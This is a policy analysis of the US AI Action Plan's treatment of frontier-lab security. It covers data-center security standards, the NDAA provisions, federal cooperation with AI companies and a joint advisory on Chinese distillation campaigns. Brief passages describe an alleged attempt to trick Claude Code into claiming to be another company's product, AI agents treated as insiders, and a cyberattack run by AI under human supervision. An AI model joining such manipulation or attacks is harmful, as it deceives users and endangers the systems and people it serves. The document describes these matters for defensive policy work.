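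Money may explain some of these choices. In his announcement of the plan, Ball described its contents as steps agencies could take over one to three years with their existing funds and legal powers. On a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Scaling Laws* (2025), he added that officials changed the scope of some actions to suit agencies' staff and funding, and did not ask agencies to move money between programs. Faster clearances might require more investigators, whereas a study would cost very little.

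The White House was also willing to put pressure on companies and institutions for other purposes. It recommended purchasing rules to counter ideological bias in AI, conditions on federal money to require DNA screening, and export controls on chipmaking components. The rejected security proposals relied on much the same tools. The administration had no general objection to these tools, so it either disagreed with using them for lab security or gave the idea little attention.

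Whether the plan adopted, narrowed or left out a proposal is more closely related to whom the proposal was meant to help than to what kind of tool it was. Both adopted proposals mainly help the government learn about AI. The plan shifted two of the narrowed proposals away from the labs, directing the cluster standards toward military and intelligence agencies and the threat-sharing program toward critical infrastructure. It kept the channel to intelligence agencies for AI developers but dropped nearly all the detail.

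Anthropic's submission allows a small check on this. It made both kinds of request to the same officials, so the company's standing with the administration cannot explain any difference in how the plan treated them. Four requests concerned the government's ability to test models: keep AISI, develop national security tests, provide classified computing and build an expert team. The plan has a counterpart for each, though the one on classified computing is for agencies' AI work in general. Of Anthropic's eight requests on lab security, the White House adopted one, narrowed three and left out four.

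Judging by these numbers, the White House appears to have been more willing to study advanced models than to make them harder to steal. The numbers are only a rough guide, because they cover just 14 proposals, some of which could be split or combined.

### Did the submissions influence the plan?

Anthropic wrote on the day of the release that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. Many do resemble it, but most of the evidence on whether officials took the ideas from Anthropic is weak.

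Shared wording is the most direct evidence that the plan drew on a submission, and there is little of it. Anthropic had asked for national security tests of powerful models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the White House used the same phrase when it recommended that CAISI test frontier systems. The phrase is common enough that two people could have written it independently. "Information Sharing and Analysis Center" also appears in both texts, but it is the standard name for such bodies in many industries. The submissions' more distinctive terms, such as SL4 and confidential computing, do not appear in the plan.

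The plan's drafters could have found precedents for both adopted proposals in earlier government documents. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum addressed voluntary testing, intelligence priorities and warnings to developers, and Anthropic encouraged the White House to use it. The tasks that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025 also included much of what later appeared in the plan.

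Several organizations also often asked for the same thing, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Just Security found that the submissions converged on a few themes, including export controls and national security, so some overlap with the plan was almost inevitable. The number of organizations behind a proposal did not decide whether the plan adopted it. Four of the organizations in the table wanted standards or research for confidential computing, and the White House left it out. Only IAPS asked for better tracking of vulnerabilities, and the plan adopted part of its proposal.

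The timing leaves limited room for influence on the first draft. The government stopped accepting comments on March 15, and Ball joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk. He told Statecraft that by late April the text was about 75% similar to the published version. IFP released its searchable database of the submissions on April 29, when that draft largely existed, to help policymakers find good ideas. Ball also said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House.

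Ideas could still have reached Ball in other ways. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he recalled reading many of the comments and discussing ideas with hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, before the plan came out. Agencies spent about two and a half months revising the draft. Most saw only the parts that concerned them, because Ball feared that letting every agency comment on everything would kill good ideas. An agency could therefore have inserted or weakened a security provision without most other agencies knowing.

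Ball called the comments "essential" in his announcement. He told Statecraft that their value was very uneven but that a small number were extremely useful, and gave the example of specific advice on electricity for data centers. He did not mention any submission that had shaped the provisions on protecting developers.

He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that officials turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the public comments to keep the plan short and focused, but he did not list them. A proposal's absence from the plan is therefore poor evidence that the White House considered it and disagreed with it.

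Ball is known to have weighed only one proposal in the table, IFP's exchange of security commitments for faster construction. He told Statecraft, whose interviewer works at IFP, that Tim Fist, the think tank's director of emerging technology policy, wanted to attach cybersecurity guarantees to contracts for federal land. Ball called such guarantees "a real thing" and was more comfortable with IFP's version than with others. But he distrusted the mechanism because the federal government, as a company's landlord, could write whatever it liked into the lease, and a later administration might use that power for something unrelated to security. He also doubted that a shortage of land was holding data centers back.

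IFP replied, in a note to the interview, that the main advantage of federal land is not the land itself but a single authority that can approve the whole project and use national security powers to speed it up. This answers Ball's point about scarcity but not his worry about leverage, which is harder to dismiss because the bargain depends on leverage. The security commitments mean little unless the government can enforce the terms of a lease, but with that power it may also enforce worse terms. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting in law what agencies may demand. The idea returned in a modest form in September 2025, when the Energy Department required a security plan from companies that wanted to build data centers at Idaho National Laboratory.

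Ball's account has limits. He was not one of the plan's three official authors, and he said he could not disclose what others had argued in private. He also told Statecraft that he had "only barely" worked with the intelligence community, a gap that matters more for lab security than for almost any other subject in the plan. The White House published no draft, so nobody outside the government can trace the changes made after April. Ball thought releasing a draft might have caused a political scandal, disturbed trade negotiations or alarmed companies.

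The submissions probably helped officials choose themes and, on subjects such as energy, details. For lab security, the only evidence of influence is the resemblance between the submissions and the plan. The best-documented link between a submission and the drafter's thinking concerns a proposal that the White House left out of the plan.

### Reactions in 2025

The plan was better than many observers had feared. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* described expectations as "rock bottom" and reported that almost everyone its author had spoken to that week was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising", although it omitted the group's proposal to require security tests of labs that wanted federal land or sensitive contracts. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the proposals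 were far better than the rhetoric around them, though he had a few worries about ambiguous wording. Praise from people who had expected the plan to ignore risk altogether is weak evidence that its security provisions were adequate.

Anthropic welcomed the plan's attention to "safety testing and security coordination". It praised CAISI and the proposed research on interpretability and control, and urged the administration to keep investing in the center. However, the points it listed as matching its own submission were about energy, permits, research computing and the government's use of AI. It did not mention clearances, standards for private clusters or procurement incentives.

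In July, Anthropic publicly pressed for stronger export controls and for requiring developers to report publicly on their safety tests, but not for the lab security requests that had gone unmet. It objected to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip Anthropic had asked the government to restrict in March. It may have expected to pursue the security requests privately, or it may have decided against answering a new and broadly friendly plan with a long list of complaints.

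*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, listed "physical and cybersecurity for frontier labs" among the plan's strengths. Bullock cited *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for the view that labs could not yet protect their weights and algorithmic secrets from China. That is a good reason to emphasize lab security, but the plan barely does. Its only action for developers mentions hackers and insiders but not the physical protection of their sites. Bullock added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

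R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came to a similar conclusion from a free-market point of view. It argued that the plan made cybersecurity "a foundational priority" and showed that the country could build both quickly and securely. It highlighted the AI-ISAC, the restrictions on foreign equipment, the tests of frontier models and the support for open models. All but the last have some bearing on security, but R Street praised the plan as a way to make the country's use of AI more secure and did not discuss its action for AI developers, which concerns protecting the companies that build AI.

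CNAS experts went through the text line by line and were more critical. Janet Egan and Morgan Peirce, for example, wanted more than the plan offered on protecting AI developers and on incident response. Michael Depp welcomed the proposal to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, but wanted the government also to support efforts to remove that bias. Like Anthropic, he pointed out a resemblance, in his case to advice that CNAS had sent in March, though the subject had little to do with theft.

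### Thin language and the case for voluntary work

Georgetown Law called the plan's safety policies "limited" and "generic", and accused it of wholly neglecting the public's concerns about AI safety. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed the work on incident response but found that the plan did less to advance AI governance. Both were writing about safety in general rather than lab security. The accusation of neglect goes too far, since the plan has a section on testing models for dangerous abilities, but "limited" and "generic" describe the provision on protecting developers fairly well. That provision is a single sentence covering threats from foreign hackers to disloyal employees, and it sets no standard and splits the lead among several agencies.

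There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary collaboration. Agencies could begin without waiting for Congress, and labs have more reason to report a breach, and less to hide it, if they expect help rather than a penalty. Security methods for AI clusters were also immature in 2025, and RAND's experts disagreed about what the higher security levels required, so a binding rule might have locked in the wrong measures. Ball's worry about box-checking also supports a voluntary start. He told Statecraft that some passages were vague because the government still needed to discuss the subject and he could not finish that work in three months.

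This argument is strongest where the government and the labs want the same thing. For example, a lab will gladly accept a warning that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of its engineers. The argument is weaker where protection costs the lab time and money. IFP argued that a company that pays for strong defenses may fall behind one that does not. Companies can learn what to do by collaborating with the government, but that does not remove their incentive to delay.

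The White House could have named one agency to lead, promised classified briefings or asked for faster clearances without imposing anything on a lab, so a preference for voluntary cooperation doesn't explain the lack of detail either. It could also have set deadlines. The plan's security actions have none, and Ball told Statecraft that the provisions of executive orders that agencies actually carry out are the ones with deadlines. For a project as difficult as a high-security data center, he suggested scheduling a visit by the president or the defense secretary instead, so that the people responsible have to have something ready to show.

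## Security standards for AI data centers, August 2025 to December 2026

When the White House called for standards for high-security AI data centers in July 2025, there was little earlier work to draw on. New America, a think tank, wrote that governments had mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary ones and had not separately tried to set cybersecurity requirements for them. Also in July, President Trump revoked President Biden's January 2025 order, which would have required companies leasing federal land for AI data centers to meet security standards.

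By December 2026, NIST had published one draft in response to the plan, and Congress had separately ordered the Defense Department to set security requirements for the AI it buys. Neither appears to have changed what any lab must do yet.

### What the older standards miss

A lab that wanted to protect a training cluster in 2025 could follow any of several general security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares the most common ones with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards it compares include NIST SP 800-53 (a large catalog of security controls), NIST SP 800-171 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It concludes that these standards work well in the settings they were written for, which do not include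 AI training.

One gap in the standards is that they do not define model weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. A checkpoint is a copy of a partly trained model that engineers save so that a run lasting weeks can resume after a hardware failure. A thief who takes a late checkpoint gets most of what the finished weights would provide. A company could meet a general standard in full and still treat its checkpoints like routine backups.

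Another gap is in detecting intruders inside a training cluster. In an ordinary data center, defenders focus on traffic entering and leaving the site, which they can route through a firewall or inspection device. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between the AI chips, over a very fast internal network called an accelerator fabric. The fabric lacks the inspection points that the standards rely on, and monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with its speed.

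The foundation also worried about the systems that administrators use to run a cluster. Each server contains a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. An attacker who gains control of the management network connecting these controllers may be able to spread across the whole cluster. Stopping the attacker is harder than on an office network, because shutting down the cluster wastes expensive computing time.

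The foundation recommended building on existing standards by writing an overlay, which adapts a general set of controls to a particular kind of system, starting from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems. In the meantime, operators could restrict access to checkpoint storage, isolate their management networks and prepare response plans for the theft of weights. Although comparing documents can identify a missing rule, it can't establish how many labs have already filled the gap themselves. The foundation thought labs and data center operators either treated their clusters like ordinary data centers or improvised their own controls, which outsiders cannot easily assess.

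### NIST's draft on AI data centers

NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, a year after the plan. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) cite the plan's call for new standards and describe their work as a foundation for later guidelines. Yang Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division and Bennett Tomlinson works at CAISI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had proposed a similar partnership, in which the division would write an AI data center standard with CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

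The draft covers the computing environment, meaning the systems that handle access, management, computation and storage for AI work. It leaves out the site's perimeter and buildings, the equipment that controls power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Guo and Tomlinson wrote that a related project would cover these. The draft discusses supply chain attacks and insiders as threats, but it gives operators little guidance on screening engineers or vetting suppliers.

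Guo and Tomlinson started from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which resemble AI clusters in many ways. They divided an AI data center into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the AI chips and the networks between them.
- The storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The access zone connects the site to users and outside data sources.
- The management zone contains the tools for running and monitoring everything else.

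An AI data center differs most from a supercomputer in its access zone. A supercomputer usually serves a limited group of researchers, while a commercial AI service answers requests from the public and fetches data from outside. Attackers can target each of these connections.

The draft identifies datasets and trained models as highly valuable and gives model weights as an example of what operators need to classify and protect. This begins to fill the first gap the foundation found. The threats include theft by employees and contractors, poisoned training data, tampered firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls hardware) and interception of traffic between data centers that train a model together. Guo and Tomlinson treated distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, a subject missing from the AI Action Plan. They also described AI agents as "insiders" because they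 can act on their own inside a system.

To reduce these risks, the draft suggests that operators record users' queries and the model's answers to spot distillation, watch for unusual access to models, and continuously check every user and device, even those already inside the network. It also recommends confidential computing, which Anthropic and others had requested in March 2025, and human approval for critical actions such as deploying a new model.

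These are suggestions, not NIST controls, which normally state something an organization must do and an assessor can check. The draft has no numbered controls, minimum requirements or way to certify a site. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledged that their list was not comprehensive and that AI data center security still lacked established standards. The draft is a preliminary step toward the new technical standards that the plan had asked for.

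Private organizations may use the draft voluntarily. It does not apply to national security systems, which include intelligence systems and most classified military ones, unless the officials responsible for them approve. The White House called for standards under a heading about data centers for military and intelligence use, but NIST's draft is mainly useful to everyone else. Anthropic and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted help for commercial labs, and in this respect the draft is closer than the plan to what they wanted.

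However, it is much less ambitious than the plan's call for sites that could resist the most capable states or the institute's request for standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5. Guo and Tomlinson mentioned state-sponsored attackers but did not say which attackers a site should be able to stop. They also did not refer to RAND's levels, so an operator could adopt every suggestion and still not know which level it had reached. Some of their suggestions also appear in RAND's benchmarks, including confidential computing and, for "some high-security AI data centers", limits on how fast data can enter or leave.

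### Comments and the next version

NIST accepted comments until September 25, 2026. It does not appear to have published the comments or a revised draft by early December. The publication page for Guo and Tomlinson showed only the July version while comments were still open.

The law firm Wiley Rein gave an early indication of what companies might object to. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it noted that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by data center operators, their customers and model owners, but focuses mostly on operators. The firm urged companies to ask for flexibility in their comments to NIST. It advises clients on such comments, so the article is partly an advertisement, but the draft's focus on operators matters for labs that rent computing power. If the lab controls who can open the weights and the cloud company controls the machines,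 a standard written mainly for the cloud company will not adequately cover access to the weights.

### Standards for state attackers, and for the government's own sites

NIST held a two-day online workshop on AI data center security a few days before releasing the draft. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), its staff organized the event with the Defense Department's supercomputing program. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists opening remarks by an official from ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The workshop therefore involved, in some way, three of the four participants the plan had named for this work: NIST, the Defense Department and the intelligence community. The agenda lists no speaker from the fourth, the National Security Council.

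Tomlinson gave a talk on a framework for an AI data center security standard. RAND presented an SL3 standard, and the SL5 Task Force presented two proposals for SL5. The task force is the nonprofit effort that the Institute for Security and Technology had described in its March 2025 submission. RAND's levels were discussed at NIST, although they do not appear in the draft.

The task force had already published a preliminary version of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, the form that the Foundation for American Innovation had recommended a month earlier. They concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. They want a lab to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

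Under this standard, a lab would do its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. The most sensitive weights would sit inside smaller "weight enclaves" on that network, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and a physical limit on the data leaving it would stop a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defense failed. Anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

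This would seriously constrain research. Labs increasingly train one model across several data centers, which must exchange data constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledged that their rules might make such training infeasible. They were also unsure whether private background checks could ever be good enough without government help. The necessary hardware does not fully exist either. For example, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers' security designs generally do not cover attackers with physical access to the chip.

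OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the document, though being acknowledged in it does not mean they endorse all of it. No government agency has adopted it, so following it is voluntary for labs.

There is probably no public standard specifically for military and intelligence AI data centers. Neither NIST's draft nor its workshop page mentions one, and Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that such standards were lacking, which they would have had little reason to do if the Defense Department had published its own. Agencies could have written a classified version. They also have older rules for sensitive sites in general, including ODNI's ICD 705, which specifies how to build rooms for handling the most secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues based their proposed buildings on ICD 705 but thought SL5 might require an updated version with additions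 for AI data centers.

### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI in a separate project. It announced the project in August 2025, shortly after the plan, in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The five proposed overlays cover generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

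The overlay for developers is the most relevant to lab security. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that this overlay would match the controls in SP 800-53 to the parts of a model that an earlier NIST guide had identified as critical for security. The project explicitly covers model weights and training data. A finished overlay would give a lab specific controls for its weights, which the data center draft does not provide, and auditors could check the lab against them.

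NIST has fallen behind its plan to release the first public draft of the overlays early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which includes software that screens résumés or loan applications. This was one of the uses furthest from frontier labs. After the project was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, its page still listed nothing further.

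NIST (2026) assumed in the outline that an organization already had the controls for moderate-impact systems. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted to start from the high-impact set because it expected state attackers. If NIST keeps the moderate starting point for its developer overlay, the overlay will have to add a great deal to protect frontier weights. Organizations will also be free to choose how much of each overlay to adopt.

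### What Congress required

The White House left procurement incentives for better security out of the plan. Five months later, Congress adopted a version of them in the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* counts the provision among its successes. The group had suggested in March 2025 that the government use contracts to improve labs' security.

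Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the department acquires, and then to change the department's contracting rules so that companies must follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must address insider threats, supply chains, tampering and theft. The law explicitly covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a model, including algorithmic insights, which are hard to guard.

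Congress wanted security to be proportional to the damage that theft or tampering could do, with priority for the most capable systems. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". That is the closest any of these documents comes to a legal requirement for SL4 or SL5. The comparison is loose, because Congress did not use RAND's scale and protection for national security systems varies a great deal with what they contain.

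The law also requires the department to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and to tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does. Both instructions give the department reason to be lenient. They are sensible, since a rule that drove the best labs away from defense work would protect very little, but a company that dislikes a rule could also use either one to argue against it.

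Congress set no deadline for the framework. *CMMC for AI*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the department only had to send Congress a progress update by June 16, 2026. The department's existing security certification for contractors, CMMC, suggests the framework could take years. Congress started CMMC in the defense act for fiscal 2020, and the department did not finalize it until autumn 2025. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published the new framework or the contracting rule.

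Two other sections of the act address AI security. Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days to write a security policy for the AI it uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes this policy as comprehensive, covering dangers such as poisoned data and unauthorized access. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives August 31, 2026 as the deadline for a report to Congress on threats and defenses.

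Section 6601 concerns the labs more directly, but it provides only for advice. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The agency must identify which parts of AI development would most help an adversary with access to them. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the NSA's director decides which companies receive the guidance and whether to classify it. The section covers part of what labs had requested in March 2025, but it does not provide the clearances their staff would need to read a classified version.

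### One weights file under three sets of rules

To see the differences, suppose a lab has a two-terabyte checkpoint of its newest model on a training cluster, and a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the engineers who can open it.

| | SP 800-171 | NIST's draft SP 800-239 | RAND's SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the file? | Only if the file contains controlled government information | Yes, as voluntary advice | Yes, as a voluntary benchmark |
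| In storage | Encryption and limited access | Access records and constant identity checks | Isolated storage with protection against eavesdropping |
| While chips use it | No specific protection | Confidential computing as an option | Confidential computing, when available |
| Leaving the site | Monitoring at the network boundary | Monitoring, with speed limits at some sites | Speed limits built into hardware |
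| Against the engineer | Screening and training | Monitoring; staffing rules are outside its scope | Advanced insider-threat program and occasional integrity tests |

SP 800-171 probably would not apply to this file. It covers sensitive but unclassified government information, which a lab's own commercial model does not normally contain. The stricter companion standard, SP 800-172, focuses on the same category, as NIST (2025) explained when it released a new draft. If the lab had trained the model on such data for an agency, the file might qualify. The lab would have to encrypt it, restrict access and keep records, but the engineer already has permission to open it. Copying it out over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes.

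An operator that followed NIST's draft would have a better chance of noticing, because it would record who opened each version of the model and look for unusual behavior, such as an engineer reading a whole checkpoint at night. The draft sets no standard for how quickly to respond, so whether anyone reacted within 27 minutes would depend on the operator. A speed limit at the gateway would help, but Guo and Tomlinson mentioned it only as an option for some high-security sites.

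At SL4, the limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage is compulsory and built into hardware, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot turn it off. If the hardware let out one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte file of weights would take about 185 days. The lab would have months to notice the theft, and the model would lose value in the meantime. RAND also calls for four independent layers of security at this level, regular tests in which staff try to steal the weights, and a ban on personal devices near the storage, so that an engineer could not simply plug in a drive.

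The 185-day figure depends on the connection speed assumed in this example. Some of RAND's experts considered such speed limits very useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. In a training cluster, the chips must read and save checkpoints at full speed, so the slow connection belongs at the edge of the cluster. The limit would not protect a second copy kept outside that edge.

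### What contracts could make binding

NIST's voluntary documents often become compulsory through contracts. Wiley Rein gives the example of SP 800-53, which federal purchasing rules and the FedRAMP program for cloud services impose on contractors. SP 800-239 could become compulsory the same way, and Congress made this more likely by directing the Defense Department to draw on NIST's SP 800 series for its framework. But inspectors must be able to check a contract's terms, so NIST or the department would first have to turn the draft's suggestions into specific requirements.

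Once the framework exists, a lab that supplies AI to the military could have to meet requirements for its weights, staff, suppliers and buildings. The hardest question will be which copies of a model the requirements cover. Section 1513 applies to AI that the department acquires and to "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The department could read this to include the lab's own training cluster, since the weights in a military data center came from there. A lab could reply that the rules must be narrowly tailored and that the department did not buy its commercial copies. Anthropic's procurement proposal had not settled this question either.

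A developer without federal contracts does not have to follow NIST's draft or overlays, the NSA's guidance, RAND's levels or SP 800-171. Its customers or insurers might still ask for some of the measures in them, and Crowell & Moring expects the Defense Department's requirements to influence the wider market because the department buys so much. The department must publish those requirements before they can have that effect, and even then a developer that sells to neither the government nor its contractors could decide that complying is not worth the cost.

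## Federal work with AI companies against theft and espionage

No binding security rules for private labs were in force by December 2026, which made the help offered in the AI Action Plan important. The plan recommended that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect against hackers and insider threats. Agencies had since set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and issued a detailed public warning about distillation. The AI-ISAC, the information-sharing center that the plan proposed, had apparently not opened, and no agency had announced a standing channel for classified warnings to labs or a faster route to security clearances.

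### An information-sharing center still on paper

Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the last substantial public update on the AI-ISAC on February 3, 2026. He described it as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials and companies were still discussing how to divide leadership and avoid duplicating the work of private groups. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Andersen saying the administration wanted to "get that relationship right".

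The center probably has no members yet. CyberScoop, a trade publication that follows CISA, had listed no newer story about it by July. That is weak evidence on its own, but a center meant to serve many industries could hardly recruit members in secret. DHS has not said publicly whether the center would admit AI labs.

Sharing also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they give the government technical signs of an attack. CNAS (2026) pointed out that the administration's approach relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible. As an example, it cited a cyberattack that people supervised but did not carry out themselves. Anthropic discovered the attack through its own monitoring, so the government depended on the company to learn of it.

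Congress let the law lapse in September 2025 and then extended it temporarily through September 30, 2026, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported that it was close to expiring again by mid-November. A company's lawyers have reason to be wary of relying on a protection that may disappear within weeks. The law is also less useful against insider threats, because a manager's suspicion about an engineer is not a technical sign of an attack.

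### What agencies built instead

President Trump ordered a different kind of cooperation in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House (2026) announced in July. The Treasury, DHS and the Defense Department run it with companies and open-source developers. They collect and check reports of flaws, and decide which flaws to fix first.

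AI developers, including some that make open models, take part in the US AI and cybersecurity coordination group, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The government worries that attackers will use advanced AI to find flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and energy networks faster than anyone can repair them.

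Gold Eagle does part of the job intended for the AI-ISAC, which may make a separate center harder to justify. It does much less of what Anthropic requested in March 2025. Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to warn labs about spies, whereas Gold Eagle mainly protects other industries using AI companies' abilities. Labs still benefit from repairs to software they use, but the White House did not mention stolen model weights, espionage or insiders in its announcement.

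A White House AI task force has also taken up cybersecurity. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller 2026) reported that CISA had been absent from public discussions of the group. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. A month earlier, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller 2026) described problems with expertise and partnerships. On November 12, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes. The standards could eventually affect lab security, but the rest of that agenda concerned attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI companies.

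The administration still prefers voluntary cooperation with AI companies. On October 1, Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

### Classified warnings and clearances

Outsiders can't easily establish whether labs receive classified warnings, because neither the agencies nor the labs would normally publicize them. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum offered willing companies partnerships to secure their AI, which could include such warnings. Congress also ordered guidance from the NSA in the intelligence provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act. The agency's director may classify that guidance, so some labs could have it without anyone else knowing.

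Public evidence suggests that no regular industry-wide program exists. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had wanted agencies to test labs' defenses, was still calling for intelligence agencies to assess the risks to AI companies and share their findings with the companies. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* also described the industry as lacking mechanisms for sharing information. ARI may not have known about a secret arrangement, but one that reached most labs would have been hard to hide from a group that works on this subject.

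There is even less sign of progress on clearances. Labs that do classified work presumably have some cleared employees, but an agency that wants to warn a lab without any still has to remove classified information from the warning first.

### The advisory on distillation

In one case, the government did publish a detailed warning. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the Chinese government ordered it.

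The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They objected to the scale of the companies' distillation, its targeting of restricted abilities and how the companies got access. The companies used ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a gray market of proxies, called "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions their companies had bought in bulk. When an American provider blocked one route, software could switch automatically to another.

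In the advisory, the agencies accused Moonshot of using a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also accused MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into believing that it was a MiniMax product. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

At least one part of the DeepSeek account needs correction or explanation. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the distillation period they gave still ends before either release. This discrepancy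 is a reason not to treat every detail as settled, but it does not refute the broader accusation.

The advisory recommends that American AI companies look for suspicious use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, and compare records with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also recommends that they subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. Altered answers could harm a legitimate customer whom a company wrongly suspects, especially if the customer does not know about the change. Comparing records is probably more valuable, because a distiller can spread its questions over many companies so that none sees the whole campaign.

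The advisory followed an April 2026 memorandum from the White House science office. According to ARI, that memorandum identified "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models and directed agencies to work with companies on sharing information and reducing the problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not mentioned distillation in their March 2025 submissions, so the government went beyond what they had requested. The plan does not mention distillation either.

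The antitrust exemptions that the Institute for Security and Technology proposed would help carry out the third recommendation, since competitors that compare customer records may worry about antitrust law as well as privacy.

### China's reply and how much distillation explains

China rejected the accusations the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called them groundless and said that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The spokesperson accused the United States of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry had not read the reports but attributed China's advances to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times,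 *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two governments (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

Chinese officials had been slightly more open to agreement in private. When US officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

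Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. It also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents it reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distill American models.

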